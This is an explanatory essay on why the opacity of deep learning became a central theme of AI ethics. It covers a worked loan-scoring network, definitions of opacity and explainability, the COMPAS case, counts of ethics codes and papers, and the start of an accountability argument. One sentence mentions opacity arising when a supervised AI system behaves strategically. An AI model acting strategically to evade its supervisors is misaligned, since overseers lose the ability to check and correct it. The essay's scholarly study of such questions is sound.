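# Why the Opacity of Deep Learning Became a Central Concern of Ethics Research

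## What does it mean to say that nobody can explain a deep learning output?

Deep learning is a form of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a long mathematical formula that turns numbers into other numbers. It can turn the pixels of an X-ray into a diagnosis, a loan applicant's finances into a credit score, or a question encoded as numbers into an answer. The formula contains a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. A procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets these weights by fitting the formula to examples. Language models such as ChatGPT work this way, as do most current systems that recognise images or speech.

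The people who build a deep learning system often cannot explain why it produced a particular output. Such systems are commonly called "black boxes" because anyone can observe their inputs and outputs, but how they work is hidden or not understood. Writers on ethics more often speak of opacity, and call a system opaque to a person who cannot trace its outputs to reasons or causes they can understand. Opacity has been one of the main themes of AI ethics since about 2016, mostly because it seems to undermine accountability for automated decisions and trust in them.

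An engineer who has a model's weights can repeat every calculation behind an output and get the same output again. The claim that nobody can explain the output is therefore false if it refers to the arithmetic. A small example helps to show what else is missing.

### From inputs to an output

A neural network is made of artificial neurons, each of which performs a short calculation. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes a neuron as multiplying each of its inputs by a weight, adding the products and another number called the bias, and passing the total through an activation function. A common activation function is max(0, z), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, with the results of one layer serving as the inputs to the next, and the last layer produces the output. The layers between the input and the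 output are called hidden layers, and a network with several of them counts as deep.

Imagine a bank that uses a very small network to decide on loans. It has two inputs, the applicant's income x and debt y, both in units of 10,000. One hidden neuron computes max(0, x − y), the amount by which income exceeds debt. The other computes max(0, y − 2), the amount by which debt exceeds 20,000. The output neuron gives the former a weight of 1 and the latter a weight of −2:

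score = max(0, x − y) − 2·max(0, y − 2)

The bank approves a loan if the score is at least 1. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and a debt of 30,000 has x = 4 and y = 3, so the score is max(0, 1) − 2·max(0, 1) = 1 − 2 = −1, and the bank refuses. (With a single hidden layer this is strictly a shallow network. A deep one repeats the same step more times.)

Suppose another bank scores its applicants with a plain weighted sum, say x − 2y, and also approves at 1. The same applicant scores 4 − 6 = −2 and is again refused, but these weights can serve as reasons almost as they stand. Every 10,000 of income adds a point and every 10,000 of debt removes two, whatever else is in an applicant's file. A clerk could write to the applicant that income added four points and debt removed six. Lenders value being able to give such reasons. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that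 the American credit-scoring company FICO cites interpretability as a motive for training its credit models with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability.

In the network, debt has no single weight. What it costs depends on which hidden neurons are above zero for the applicant in question, and there are four possibilities:

| Applicant's position | Score | Points lost per extra 10,000 of debt, within the row |
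|---|---|---|
| Income above debt, debt up to 20,000 | x − y | 1 |
| Income above debt, debt over 20,000 | x − 3y + 4 | 3 |
| Income not above debt, debt up to 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Income not above debt, debt over 20,000 | 4 − 2y | 2 |

The refused applicant belongs in the second row, where each 10,000 of debt lowers the score by three points. None of the weights is 3. The total is three because debt affects this applicant's score through both hidden neurons, whereas for another applicant it might act through only one or neither. Someone with the complete list of weights therefore still has to work out how they combine for each applicant. With two hidden neurons, that takes a few minutes and gives a fairly clear explanation: the applicant gained one point for the surplus of income over debt and lost two for debt over 20,000. With the same debt and an income of 60,000, the applicant would have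 got the loan.

### Where the weights come from

Each hidden neuron in the loan network has a meaning in ordinary language, because whoever makes up an example can pick weights that have one. Training picks them on other grounds. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, a primer for high-school students, go through the procedure. The builder fixes the number of layers and neurons and gives every weight and bias a random starting value. The builder then runs the network on examples with known answers, in this case past borrowers and whether they repaid, and measures the error, most simply as the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the right ones. Calculus supplies the gradient, which records for each weight how fast the error would grow if that weight rose a little. Training then moves every weight a small step in the direction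 that shrinks the error:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each step. The computer repeats the round, usually on small random batches of examples, until further steps bring little improvement.

A single step on the loan network shows what kind of history a weight has. Suppose the bank's records contain a past borrower with exactly the refused applicant's figures who repaid in full, and the builder wants such borrowers to score 1. The network gives −1, so the squared error is 4. Both hidden neurons have the value 1 for this borrower, and the gradient for each of the two output weights comes to 2 × (−1 − 1) × 1 = −4. At a learning rate of 0.1 both weights rise by 0.4, from 1 to 1.4 and from −2 to −1.6. The score moves from −1 to −0.2 and the squared error falls to 1.44. (A real step would adjust the hidden neurons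 too.)

The penalty for debt over 20,000 shrank because shrinking it reduced the error on one record. Nobody judged that the bank had been too hard on people in debt. After many thousands of records, each weight is the sum of its starting value and a long series of such small corrections. A bank could log them all, but an applicant who asked for the reasons behind the penalty would get a very long list of these corrections.

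The hidden neurons come about in the same way. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe image-classifying networks in which the first layer typically detects edges, the second detects arrangements of edges, and later layers detect parts of familiar objects. The training procedure finds these features in the data, without engineers designing them. People happen to have a word for edges, but the procedure doesn't favour patterns that have one, because it measures only error.

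### Why size makes the difference

A hidden neuron like those in the loan network is either at zero or above it, so each added neuron can double the number of rows in the table. Two neurons give four rows, and twenty, with enough inputs, give up to about a million. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, note that the number of such regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers, but that it is also possible to construct networks with only one region. The exponential figure is therefore an upper limit and does not measure how complicated the networks in use are.

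The safer argument is based on the length of the calculation. Deep networks may have billions of parameters (weights and biases together), and LaCroix and Prince (2023) conclude in *Deep Learning and Ethics* that nobody can understand them by examination alone. A person doing one multiplication per second without sleeping would need almost 32 years to do a billion. They would then have the same score the computer had already produced, and would hardly be closer to knowing why it came out that way.

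Each applicant falls in only one row, and within that row even an enormous network of this type is a weighted sum, which the bank could calculate. Some methods for explaining models start from a similar idea. But a sum over thousands of inputs is hard to understand, and it may no longer hold if the applicant's figures change even slightly.

The difficulty, then, comes more from a model's size and complexity than from its being a neural network. Lipton argues that no type of model is inherently interpretable, since a weighted sum with very many terms or a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a short sum can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity, because people who get vaccinated differ from those who don't.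 Conversely, Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, exclude small trained models from their discussion because they may be transparent.

### Opaque to whom, and when?

Many decisions go unexplained for reasons unrelated to the size of a network. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), distinguished three forms of opacity that people often conflate. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state does not disclose how its system works. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read or write code. The third is a mismatch between how these systems work and how people think. Training adjusts a very large number of weights at once over inputs with many features, while people reason with a few considerations at a time and expect each to mean something. *Data over dialogue* (2025),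 a chapter on AI in medicine, calls this third form "cognitive mismatch".

Burrell illustrates the mismatch with a spam filter that ignores word order and adds up a weight for each word in an email. A person reading a message from a stranger who needs help to move a fortune out of Nigeria recognises an old swindle from the improbable wealth, the plea and the promised share. Nothing in the filter corresponds to that story. It classifies the message by adding many small weights, a good number of them on everyday words that nobody would name as signs of fraud. One can print the whole list of weights, and every entry is accurate, yet the list does not resemble any reason a reader would give for distrusting the message. The filter is a weighted sum, like the second bank's score, so Burrell's example supports Lipton's point that a mismatch requires many terms but not a neural network.

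Distinguishing the three forms is useful in practice because they call for different remedies. Companies can address secrecy by disclosing their code, or by giving an auditor access if they have a good reason to keep it from the public. Education can address illiteracy, as can experts who act on behalf of the people affected. These remedies do little about the mismatch, because even a highly trained auditor with full access faces it. The options for mismatch are to use simpler models, test how the system behaves from outside, or not use such systems for certain purposes. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) is more hopeful, arguing that systems with a built-in capacity to explain themselves could relieve both illiteracy and mismatch. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends Burrell's principle to AI regulation and adds further forms of opacity,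 including one that results when the system under supervision behaves strategically.

On this view, opacity is a relation between a system and a person. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the classic definition, which comes from a debate about computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given moment if the person does not then know all its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether its result deserves belief. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of creature they are. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans because they are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

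By this definition, the loan network is opaque to an applicant who has only the refusal letter. It is opaque to a clerk only until the clerk works out the four rows. Similarly, Humphreys allows that if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that now need simulation, the simulation would no longer be opaque. So the statement that nobody can explain a system's outputs can stop being true. Wood and Rebera call virtually all systems trained on large datasets opaque in principle as well as in practice, because such systems determine part of their own programming without a human necessarily overseeing it. This conclusion seems unjustified, because someone might later find out what a weight does even if nobody oversaw how it got its value.

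Because the definition refers to "all" the relevant elements, it also matters what counts as relevant. Humphreys gives the case of a mathematical proof in which one reader counts a certain step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to mention. Similarly, if every multiplication in a large network counts as relevant, the network will stay opaque to everyone. If an applicant needs only the few facts that made the difference between a loan and a refusal, much less knowledge might be enough, and the question becomes whether anyone can extract those facts reliably.

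The definition covers whole processes, including those in which a model is only one part. *On Humphreys Opacity Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), a Crooked Timber blog post, applies it to organisations: when an administration adds language models to its procedures, the models replace steps that people could previously survey.

*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) classifies cases of opacity by who lacks the relevant knowledge. In shallow opacity, it is the decision subject, the person about whom someone else decides. The bank tells the applicant that "the system has decided", although it could find out the grounds if it wanted to. Müller treats this as a matter of power, and it can occur with any software or none. In standard opacity, the experts lack the knowledge too, so the decision-maker, the organisation that uses the system, has no grounds to pass on. This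 is the ordinary black box of machine learning and corresponds to Burrell's mismatch. Deep opacity concerns data. No analyst can know what a dataset might reveal when combined with other datasets or analysed with methods that do not exist yet. The bank may understand its network perfectly and still be unable to tell the applicant what someone could one day infer from the income and debt figures on file. This affects informed consent and promises of anonymity. For an applicant who wants to know why the loan was refused, the distinction between shallow and standard opacity matters far more, because it determines whether the bank could explain the decision if it chose to.

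### Transparency, interpretability, explainability

Authors in this literature have three words for the opposite of opacity and use them loosely. The distinctions below follow the most useful existing usages.

Transparency is the availability of information about a system, including its code, its data, its purpose and where the organisation uses it. LaCroix and Prince call a system transparent if all the details of its operation are known, but they stress that people may still fail to understand how it reaches a decision. They also cite the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm, of how the program carries it out, and of what happened in a particular run on particular hardware and data. By that measure, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was transparent only at the level of the algorithm, because the company described the architecture but withheld the code and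 the learned weights, and its successor GPT-4 was transparent at none of these levels.

An interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output without a separate explanation. A model passes Lipton's strictest test, simulatability, if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and weights in a reasonable time. The loan network passes. The terms are unsettled, though. Lipton files the test under "transparency", and ten years later *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes interpretability as an ill-defined concept.

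Explainability is the capacity of a system, or of a method applied to it, to give an understandable account of why the system produced an output. A post-hoc explanation is an account that a separate procedure produces afterwards, without changing the model. Such an explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, and it can be plausible without being faithful.

These properties don't always occur together. A bank that publishes a network of a billion weights, along with the code and training data, is about as transparent as a bank can be, but it has explained nothing to the applicant. With very little transparency, a bank can still give a faithful explanation if it keeps the small loan formula secret but truthfully writes that debt over 20,000 outweighed the surplus of income.

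### Causes and reasons

Even that truthful letter may leave the applicant dissatisfied, with some reason. "Why did you refuse me?" can be a request for the causes of the refusal or for reasons that justify it. Müller, whose example is a rejected credit card application, holds that people in this position want a justification, not just a causal explanation, because they worry that the decision rested on the wrong criteria. Müller also quotes Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's version of Humphreys's definition, which replaces the elements of the process with the steps of the *justification*.

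The loan network shows the difference between the two requests. The causes of its output are completely known: debt over 20,000 subtracted two points, the surplus of income added one, and the pass mark is 1. Deciding whether a debt of 30,000 is a good reason to turn down someone who earns 40,000 would also require evidence about how often such borrowers default, knowledge of the law, and a view of what a lender may fairly hold against people, none of which is in the weights. The penalty is −2 because that value fitted the bank's past records, and if those records reflect years of unfair lending, so does the penalty. People can therefore inspect every number in a model and still find no justification to give the applicant, so the bank would have to supply one. Müller makes the related point that the aim, for now, is to enable the people who use an AI system to explain the decisions they base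 on it, and that nobody should expect the system to explain its own reasoning.

The cause of an output still matters. Suppose a bank that uses a much larger neural network tells an applicant in a letter that their debt was too high, when the score actually depended on their postcode. High debt may be an excellent reason to refuse a loan, but the letter is useless to the applicant, who could pay off the debt, apply again and be refused again.

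## How did opacity become a main theme of ethics research?

Well before any bank or court could have used deep learning, people complained that computers were making decisions by hidden rules. These complaints were about rules that programmers had written by hand, and the critics mostly wanted the owners to publish them.

### Secret rules

In *Shaping the Web* (2000), the information systems researcher Lucas Introna and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that the way search engines indexed and ranked pages systematically favoured some sites over others, and that users had little chance of noticing because the companies kept their rules secret. As a first step, they asked for the rules to be disclosed in terms that most web users could follow. They knew that site owners might exploit published rules to climb the rankings, but thought this would do less damage if everyone knew how a given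 search engine was skewed.

The legal scholar Danielle Citron examined automated decisions by American public agencies in *Technological Due Process* (2008). In one of her cases, programmers translating Colorado's rules on food stamps and medical aid into code introduced more than 900 incorrect rules, and the benefits system then made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. People who lost benefits to automated systems often received notices that did not explain why. Yet anyone able to read the program could have found the faulty rules. Citron therefore asked agencies to keep audit trails of the rules applied in each case and to open their code to outside inspection.

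The law professor Frank Pasquale gave the complaint a popular name with *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about credit scores, search engines and finance. Pasquale used "black box" both in its usual sense and to mean the data recorder in an aircraft. Companies were recording more and more about people, who could find out less and less about the companies. Some firms kept information secret with passwords or legal protection, while others buried what they had to disclose under needless complexity. Pasquale called the result opacity and defined it as "remediable incomprehensibility", meaning that the companies could explain themselves if somebody made them.

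### From 2012 to 2016

Deep learning cast doubt on whether opacity could be remedied. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a contest in which programs name the objects in photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for about 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the runner-up. According to *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024), many people regard this victory as the point at which deep learning became the leading approach. Companies soon built such networks into products. By publishing one of these networks in full, a firm would have met the demand that Introna, Nissenbaum and Citron had made of search companies and public agencies, but it would still have explained nothing to the people affected.

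Several events in 2016 then brought the subject to different audiences. In January Jenna Burrell's paper distinguished this difficulty from secrecy and technical illiteracy. In April the European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. That summer Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, two researchers at Oxford, told machine-learning specialists that the regulation would create a "right to explanation", but lawyers soon disputed this reading. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would offend again.

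In August the American military's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme called Explainable AI, which funded research teams until 2021. DARPA wanted methods that would help analysts and operators understand a system well enough to know when to rely on it. These people use a system's outputs in their work, whereas Citron had been thinking of the people affected by them. A literature review written for the programme, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), treats ethics as one of several aspects of explainable systems. Much of the money for explanation research thus came from an agency that had its own reasons for wanting it, although anyone with an ethical purpose could use the resulting methods.

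### Six concerns about algorithms

In December 2016 Brent Mittelstadt and four colleagues published *The Ethics of Algorithms*, a review that gave the scattered literature a common framework. The review starts with an algorithm's role in a decision. Someone uses the algorithm to turn data into evidence for a conclusion, and the conclusion then prompts an action. The evidence can be defective, the action can have bad effects, and it can be hard to trace a harm back through the process. The review divides these problems into six concerns, which the bank with its loan network can illustrate.

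| Concern | What can go wrong | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive evidence | A statistical pattern leaves the single case uncertain | Many past borrowers with this much debt defaulted, but this applicant might repay |
| Inscrutable evidence | Nobody can follow the path from data to conclusion | The bank cannot tell how income and debt led to the score |
| Misguided evidence | The data are faulty or one-sided | The records date from years of unfair lending |
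| Unfair outcomes | The action wrongs some people, even if the evidence is good | Accurate scores still shut a poor district out of credit |
| Transformative effects | The system changes how people live and what others know about them | Customers arrange their spending to please the score |
| Traceability | It is hard to find the cause of a harm and the person who should answer for it | A wrongful refusal involves a data supplier, a developer and a clerk |

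The map places opacity under inscrutable evidence. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI*, a web page that uses the same categories, explains that when someone uses data as evidence for a conclusion, others may reasonably expect to understand and examine the connection. Outsiders may be unable to do this because they have no access to the data, or because the system combines so many features that their contributions are hard to work out. In Burrell's terms, these causes are secrecy and mismatch, which the map puts in the same category.

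On this map, opacity is a flaw in the evidence and does not by itself wrong anyone. It becomes more serious if it hinders efforts to deal with the other five concerns. The case for this is strongest with traceability, which is connected to the "responsibility gap" that the philosopher Andreas Matthias had already described in 2004 around machines that learn. The case is weaker for unfair outcomes, because a regulator who wants to know whether the bank refuses women more often than men with similar finances can compare the refusals without knowing anything about hidden neurons. ProPublica's reporters worked in much this way.

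### COMPAS

Northpointe, now called Equivant, produced COMPAS, which gave defendants risk scores from 1 to 10. The company calculated the scores from criminal records and a 137-item questionnaire that did not ask about race. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not, 44.9% of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants.

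Northpointe replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, so a score meant the same thing for both groups. Both sides' figures were correct, and mathematicians and statisticians soon proved that an imperfect score cannot meet both standards when two groups reoffend at different rates. The dispute was therefore about which standard of fairness a court should use. A full explanation of each score would not have settled that question, and the reporters had found the disparity without such an explanation.

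A court case brought opacity into the discussion. In 2013 the police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis as the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, one of them fleeing an officer. The judge mentioned that COMPAS had rated Loomis a high risk to the community and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, partly because Northpointe treated COMPAS's weighting of factors as a trade secret, so he could not challenge the score's accuracy.

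The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the appeal in *State v. Loomis* in July 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and records used for the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. For future cases, it required a written warning telling judges, among other things, that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors. Justice Shirley Abrahamson noted in a separate opinion that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and had got few answers. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

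Writers on AI ethics have cited COMPAS ever since as the standard example of a black box. As far as anyone outside the company can tell, it involved no deep learning. Northpointe's guide for practitioners describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five quantities, such as age and history of violence, but leaves out the weights, as if the second bank had given its formula, x − 2y, without the 1 and the 2. Cynthia Rudin and two colleagues tried in 2020 to reconstruct the scores from the Florida data. The scores did not seem to depend linearly on age, so they doubted that even this description was accurate, a doubt the company could have resolved by disclosing how it calculated the scores.

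Accurate prediction did not require a complicated model either. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that COMPAS predicted correctly for about 65% of the Florida defendants, and that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions reached about 67%. People they recruited online, with no legal training, did about as well from a short description of each defendant. Rudin and other colleagues used a computer to search for the best short list of rules, and found one simple enough to memorise. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no new arrest for everyone else. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS.

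These results come from a single county and don't reveal what is inside COMPAS. But they show that a court could have had about the same accuracy from a rule that Loomis could read and challenge. He couldn't do that with COMPAS because its workings were a trade secret, a problem that Pasquale had described a year earlier and that could be remedied.

### Conferences and codes of principles

In 2014, computing researchers began meeting at a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. The workshop led to a full conference in 2018, now known as FAccT, which also has transparency in its name. A second conference, on AI, ethics and society (AIES), began the same year. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) counts 942 papers at FAccT and 833 at AIES up to July 2025. The two conferences gave researchers regular places to publish on opacity, whereas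 in 2015 they had to persuade a journal of law, sociology or computing that the subject belonged there.

Meanwhile, companies, governments and charities were publishing many sets of principles for AI. Luciano Floridi, who had worked with Mittelstadt to map the debate on the ethics of algorithms, chaired a committee that tried to reduce them to a common core. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared six sets and found that most of their content fitted the four principles familiar from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. It added a fifth for AI, explicability, which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works.

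A doctor's reasons are not always clear either, but medical ethics had managed without a principle of explicability. The committee thought AI needed one because people could not apply the other four principles without it. To judge whether a system does good or harm, for example, they have to understand what it does. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI, of which Floridi was a member, made explicability one of its four principles, which brought the word into European policy. Whether accountability depends on intelligibility is debatable, but explicability includes both by definition, which makes the connection easy to take for granted.

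### Counting the codes

The best-known evidence of the theme's importance comes from *Artificial Intelligence* by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), who searched the web until April 2019 for documents that set out ethical principles for AI. They found 84, including 19 from private companies and 18 from government agencies, and sorted the passages in each by theme. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, ahead of justice and fairness in 68. Responsibility, which includes accountability, appeared in 60 and trust in 28. Of the 84 documents, 88% were issued after 2016.

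The 73 were counted under a category that includes explainability, interpretability and understandability, but also "communication", "disclosure" and "showing". Some issuers wanted developers to publish source code, while others wanted them to state where they use AI, what its limits are, or how much they invest in it. A government that promised only to publish its spending on AI could have counted towards the 73. The figure therefore measures agreement on transparency, not how many issuers were worried about networks whose builders cannot explain them.

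The 88% figure needs similar care because it shows only that organisations began to write AI principles in large numbers after 2016. They might have given transparency just as much weight in 2010 if they had been writing such documents then. Jobin and colleagues also point out that no proper index of these documents exists and that their search probably favoured documents in English.

Corrêa and colleagues later read 200 documents from 37 countries. Almost two thirds of the documents date from 2017 to 2019, and 61 from 2018 alone. In the documents from 2014, fairness, reliability and dignity were the most frequent principles, and transparency was not in the top ten. Accountability, beneficence and privacy drew more attention in 2016, and the most frequent principle was accountability in 2017 and transparency in 2018. So concern about transparency grew because the documents gave it more prominence,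 as well as because there were more documents. The early rankings probably reflect only a handful of documents, though, and the transparency category again includes explainability and auditing.

The two samples also overlap, so the larger count does not independently confirm the smaller. Both contain, for instance, the principles of the telecoms company Telefónica and the Toronto Declaration on discrimination in machine learning. Two other counts, which Corrêa and colleagues summarise, put transparency lower. Thilo Hagendorff, in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), selected about twenty internationally influential guidelines, and Jessica Fjeld and colleagues (2020) compared 36 prominent ones.

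| Count | Documents | Share naming transparency | Principles named more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 87% | None |
| Hagendorff | About 20 | 68% | Accountability, privacy and justice (77% each) |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 94% | Fairness (100%), privacy and accountability (97% each) |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Over 78% | None |

Transparency is common in all four, but its top ranking depends on which documents are collected and how their words are grouped. Hagendorff listed explainability separately from transparency and found it in fewer documents.

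Corrêa and colleagues compare two documents that both call for explanations but differ in what they ask for. The first refers to audits and to people's right to know, which implies that somebody has a duty to tell them. The second says people should be able to "look under the hood" of a model and get explanations suited to each audience, but it mentions no right or duty. A loan applicant could appeal to the first document but would get little help from the second.

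### Counting the research

In *The Role of Explainable AI in the Research Field of AI Ethics*, Vainio-Pekka, Agbese and colleagues (2023) searched five databases for peer-reviewed papers from 2012 to 2021. After removing duplicates and irrelevant results, they had 2,192 papers on AI ethics, of which 503 used empirical data. They connected 142 of those 503 papers (28%) with explainable AI. One of the 142 appeared in 2017 and none earlier. There were 16 in 2018, 40 in 2019 and 52 in 2020.

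The 28% is a generous figure, because the authors decided in advance to include papers on algorithmic bias. They sorted each of the 142 papers by its main focus:

| Main focus | Papers | Share of the 142 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 65 | 46% |
| People's attitudes to opaque systems | 40 | 28% |
| The black box itself | 31 | 22% |
| Accountability | 6 | 4% |

Many of the papers on bias describe ways of cleaning a dataset, which a bank could do without being able to explain a single score. Counting only the 31 papers on black boxes reduces the share of the 503 papers to 6%, the same as for education and below self-driving vehicles (58 papers) and healthcare (54). An intermediate count, of the 62 papers mainly about explainability or transparency, gives 12%.

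Vainio-Pekka and colleagues also excluded every paper without data, which removed three quarters of the AI ethics papers they had found. The excluded papers include philosophical and legal arguments about opacity, and conceptual work like Burrell's and Mittelstadt's. The count therefore provides little evidence of how prominent opacity was in ethical theory, but it suggests that the theory was ahead of the evidence. Writers usually gave accountability as the reason to worry about opacity, yet the count includes only six papers in ten years that made accountability their main focus, and Vainio-Pekka and colleagues classed just one of these as fully about explainability.

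Explainability's share of the empirical papers also fell, from 43% in 2019 to 31% in 2020 and 19% in 2021, although the search ended before the end of 2021. The authors attribute this decline to faster growth in empirical work on AI ethics in general.

Technical research on explanation kept growing. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) covers 5,199 papers published up to the end of 2022, mostly in computer science, and finds that the subject expanded most strongly into other fields in 2016, 2018 and 2021. But Jacovi searched mainly by keywords such as "explainable AI", which are much newer than the research they describe. In the 1970s, for example, engineers at Stanford had already made the medical program MYCIN answer questions about its own reasoning. Part of the apparent growth may therefore come from researchers adopting a common name.

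*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), the most recent count, uses a language model to group 235 articles from AIES and FAccT by the words they use. The articles were selected by keyword for a review of trustworthiness. The largest group, with 85 articles, concerns transparency and accountability, followed by explanations with 72, fairness with 49, and ethical principles with 29. The first two groups, which concern opacity in a broad sense, make up two thirds of the sample. The proportion for the conferences as a whole must be lower, because articles on trustworthy AI are especially likely to discuss transparency, but nobody appears to have published that figure.

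In the same analysis, articles on transparency are close in vocabulary to those on fairness and ethics, while articles on explanations differ from all three. By 2025, it seems, people writing about openness towards the public were no longer discussing quite the same questions as people writing about explaining outputs, even at the same conferences.

### Why the concern grew

Almost everything that might explain the growth happened between 2016 and 2018, so the explanations are hard to tell apart by date. They can still be compared with what people wrote about.

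The spread of deep learning better explains why concern about opacity lasted than why it began. It cannot have started the concern, because search rankings, Colorado's benefits code, Burrell's spam filter and COMPAS all caused alarm without it. If secrecy had been the only problem, disclosure laws could in principle have solved it, and the subject might have become a specialty of administrative lawyers. Networks that people still could not explain after disclosure gave philosophers and computer scientists a reason to stay involved.

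The European regulation fits the dates best, since it took effect in 2018, the peak year for codes of principles. Corrêa and colleagues also found that government bodies mention transparency more than any other principle, in 89.5% of their documents, while companies most often mention reliability and campaigning organisations fairness. But Jobin and colleagues found that issuers justified transparency mainly as a way to prevent harm and improve AI, and that only some documents mentioned legal benefits. Technical researchers seem to have read little law. The percentages for Jacovi's collection imply that its computer science papers cite law papers only about fifty times, and nearly half of those citations go to a single article, *Accountable Algorithms*. In it, Joshua Kroll and colleagues doubted that publishing source code makes a decision-maker accountable.

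Scandals drew attention to AI. Besides COMPAS, Corrêa and colleagues name two from 2018: the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car, and Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data for political advertising. Cambridge Analytica's offence was using people's data without their consent. After the Uber crash, American investigators used the car's records to reconstruct, second by second, how its software had classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Neither scandal was about an output that nobody could explain. Scandals made people want rules for AI in general, and may have helped make opacity a main theme mostly by bringing more people to the conferences and committees that then discussed it.

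Hagendorff argues that guidelines keep returning to principles such as accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness because these are the easiest for engineers to express in mathematics and treat with technical fixes. The guidelines contained much less on the poorly paid workers who label data, the environmental impact of AI, or its military uses. Corrêa and colleagues make a similar point about transparency. Interpretability was an established research area with its own techniques, and people are more comfortable raising a problem they know how to begin solving.

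Some of the evidence supports this. Jobin and colleagues found that the issuers that proposed technical solutions to the lack of transparency were mostly companies, whereas data protection offices and non-profit organisations preferred audits. In Jacovi's collection, the two computer science papers that other computer scientists cite most each introduce a general-purpose method for explaining a model's predictions. They date from 2016 and 2017, just before the boom in codes. Of Vainio-Pekka and colleagues' 142 papers, 83 propose a new solution of some kind, while 14 test an existing one.

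But Hagendorff's account applies to fairness and privacy as much as to opacity, so it can't explain why transparency overtook them. If researchers had chosen topics for engineers' convenience, bias would have become the main theme, because 32 of the same 142 papers offer a computational tool against bias and only 12 offer one for opening black boxes. The preference for technical problems probably affected how researchers studied opacity more than whether they chose to study it. It may be why they produced so many explanation methods and so few studies of who is responsible for an unexplained decision.

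Jobin and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the emphasis on transparency in the codes of principles. Transparency is mainly a means to other ends, such as fairness or safety, and people who disagree about the ends can often agree on the means. Northpointe's critics and defenders held standards of fairness that could not both be met, but a government agency, a software company and a civil rights group can all endorse a statement in favour of transparency, especially if it leaves open who must disclose what to whom.

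## Why would an unexplained decision leave nobody accountable?

A call for transparency doesn't make anyone answer for a decision unless it also specifies who must answer and to whom. In the 2000s, critics often said the European Union lacked accountability, but people used the word for almost anything good about a government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) compared the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower one.

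Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a superior. Consequences range from fines to bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament acts on it. But consequences have to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

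Transparency gives a forum something to ask about, but Bovens does not count it as accountability. A bank that posts its code on a website informs the public, but no particular person or body can make the bank answer questions about the code.

For the refused loan applicant, the definition raises three questions. Does the loan officer have to answer, or the bank, or the firm that built the network? Do they answer to a regulator, a court, an ombudsman or the applicant? Do they have to explain this one refusal, the bank's lending policy, or its decision to buy the system?

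Working out who must answer for a decision was difficult long before AI. Decisions in large organisations pass through so many people that outsiders can rarely tell who contributed what. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with it: treat the organisation as a single actor, hold the person at the top responsible, hold every member responsible for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers the last the fairest, but courts often prefer to deal with the organisation because then they don't need to find out which official did what. A court could do the same with the bank, so if opacity leaves nobody accountable, it must do more than add another contributor to the decision.

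### The argument from opacity

The argument that opacity leaves nobody accountable has five premises. The first three are about giving answers, and the last two are about facing consequences.

1. People are accountable for a decision only if they can explain and justify it.
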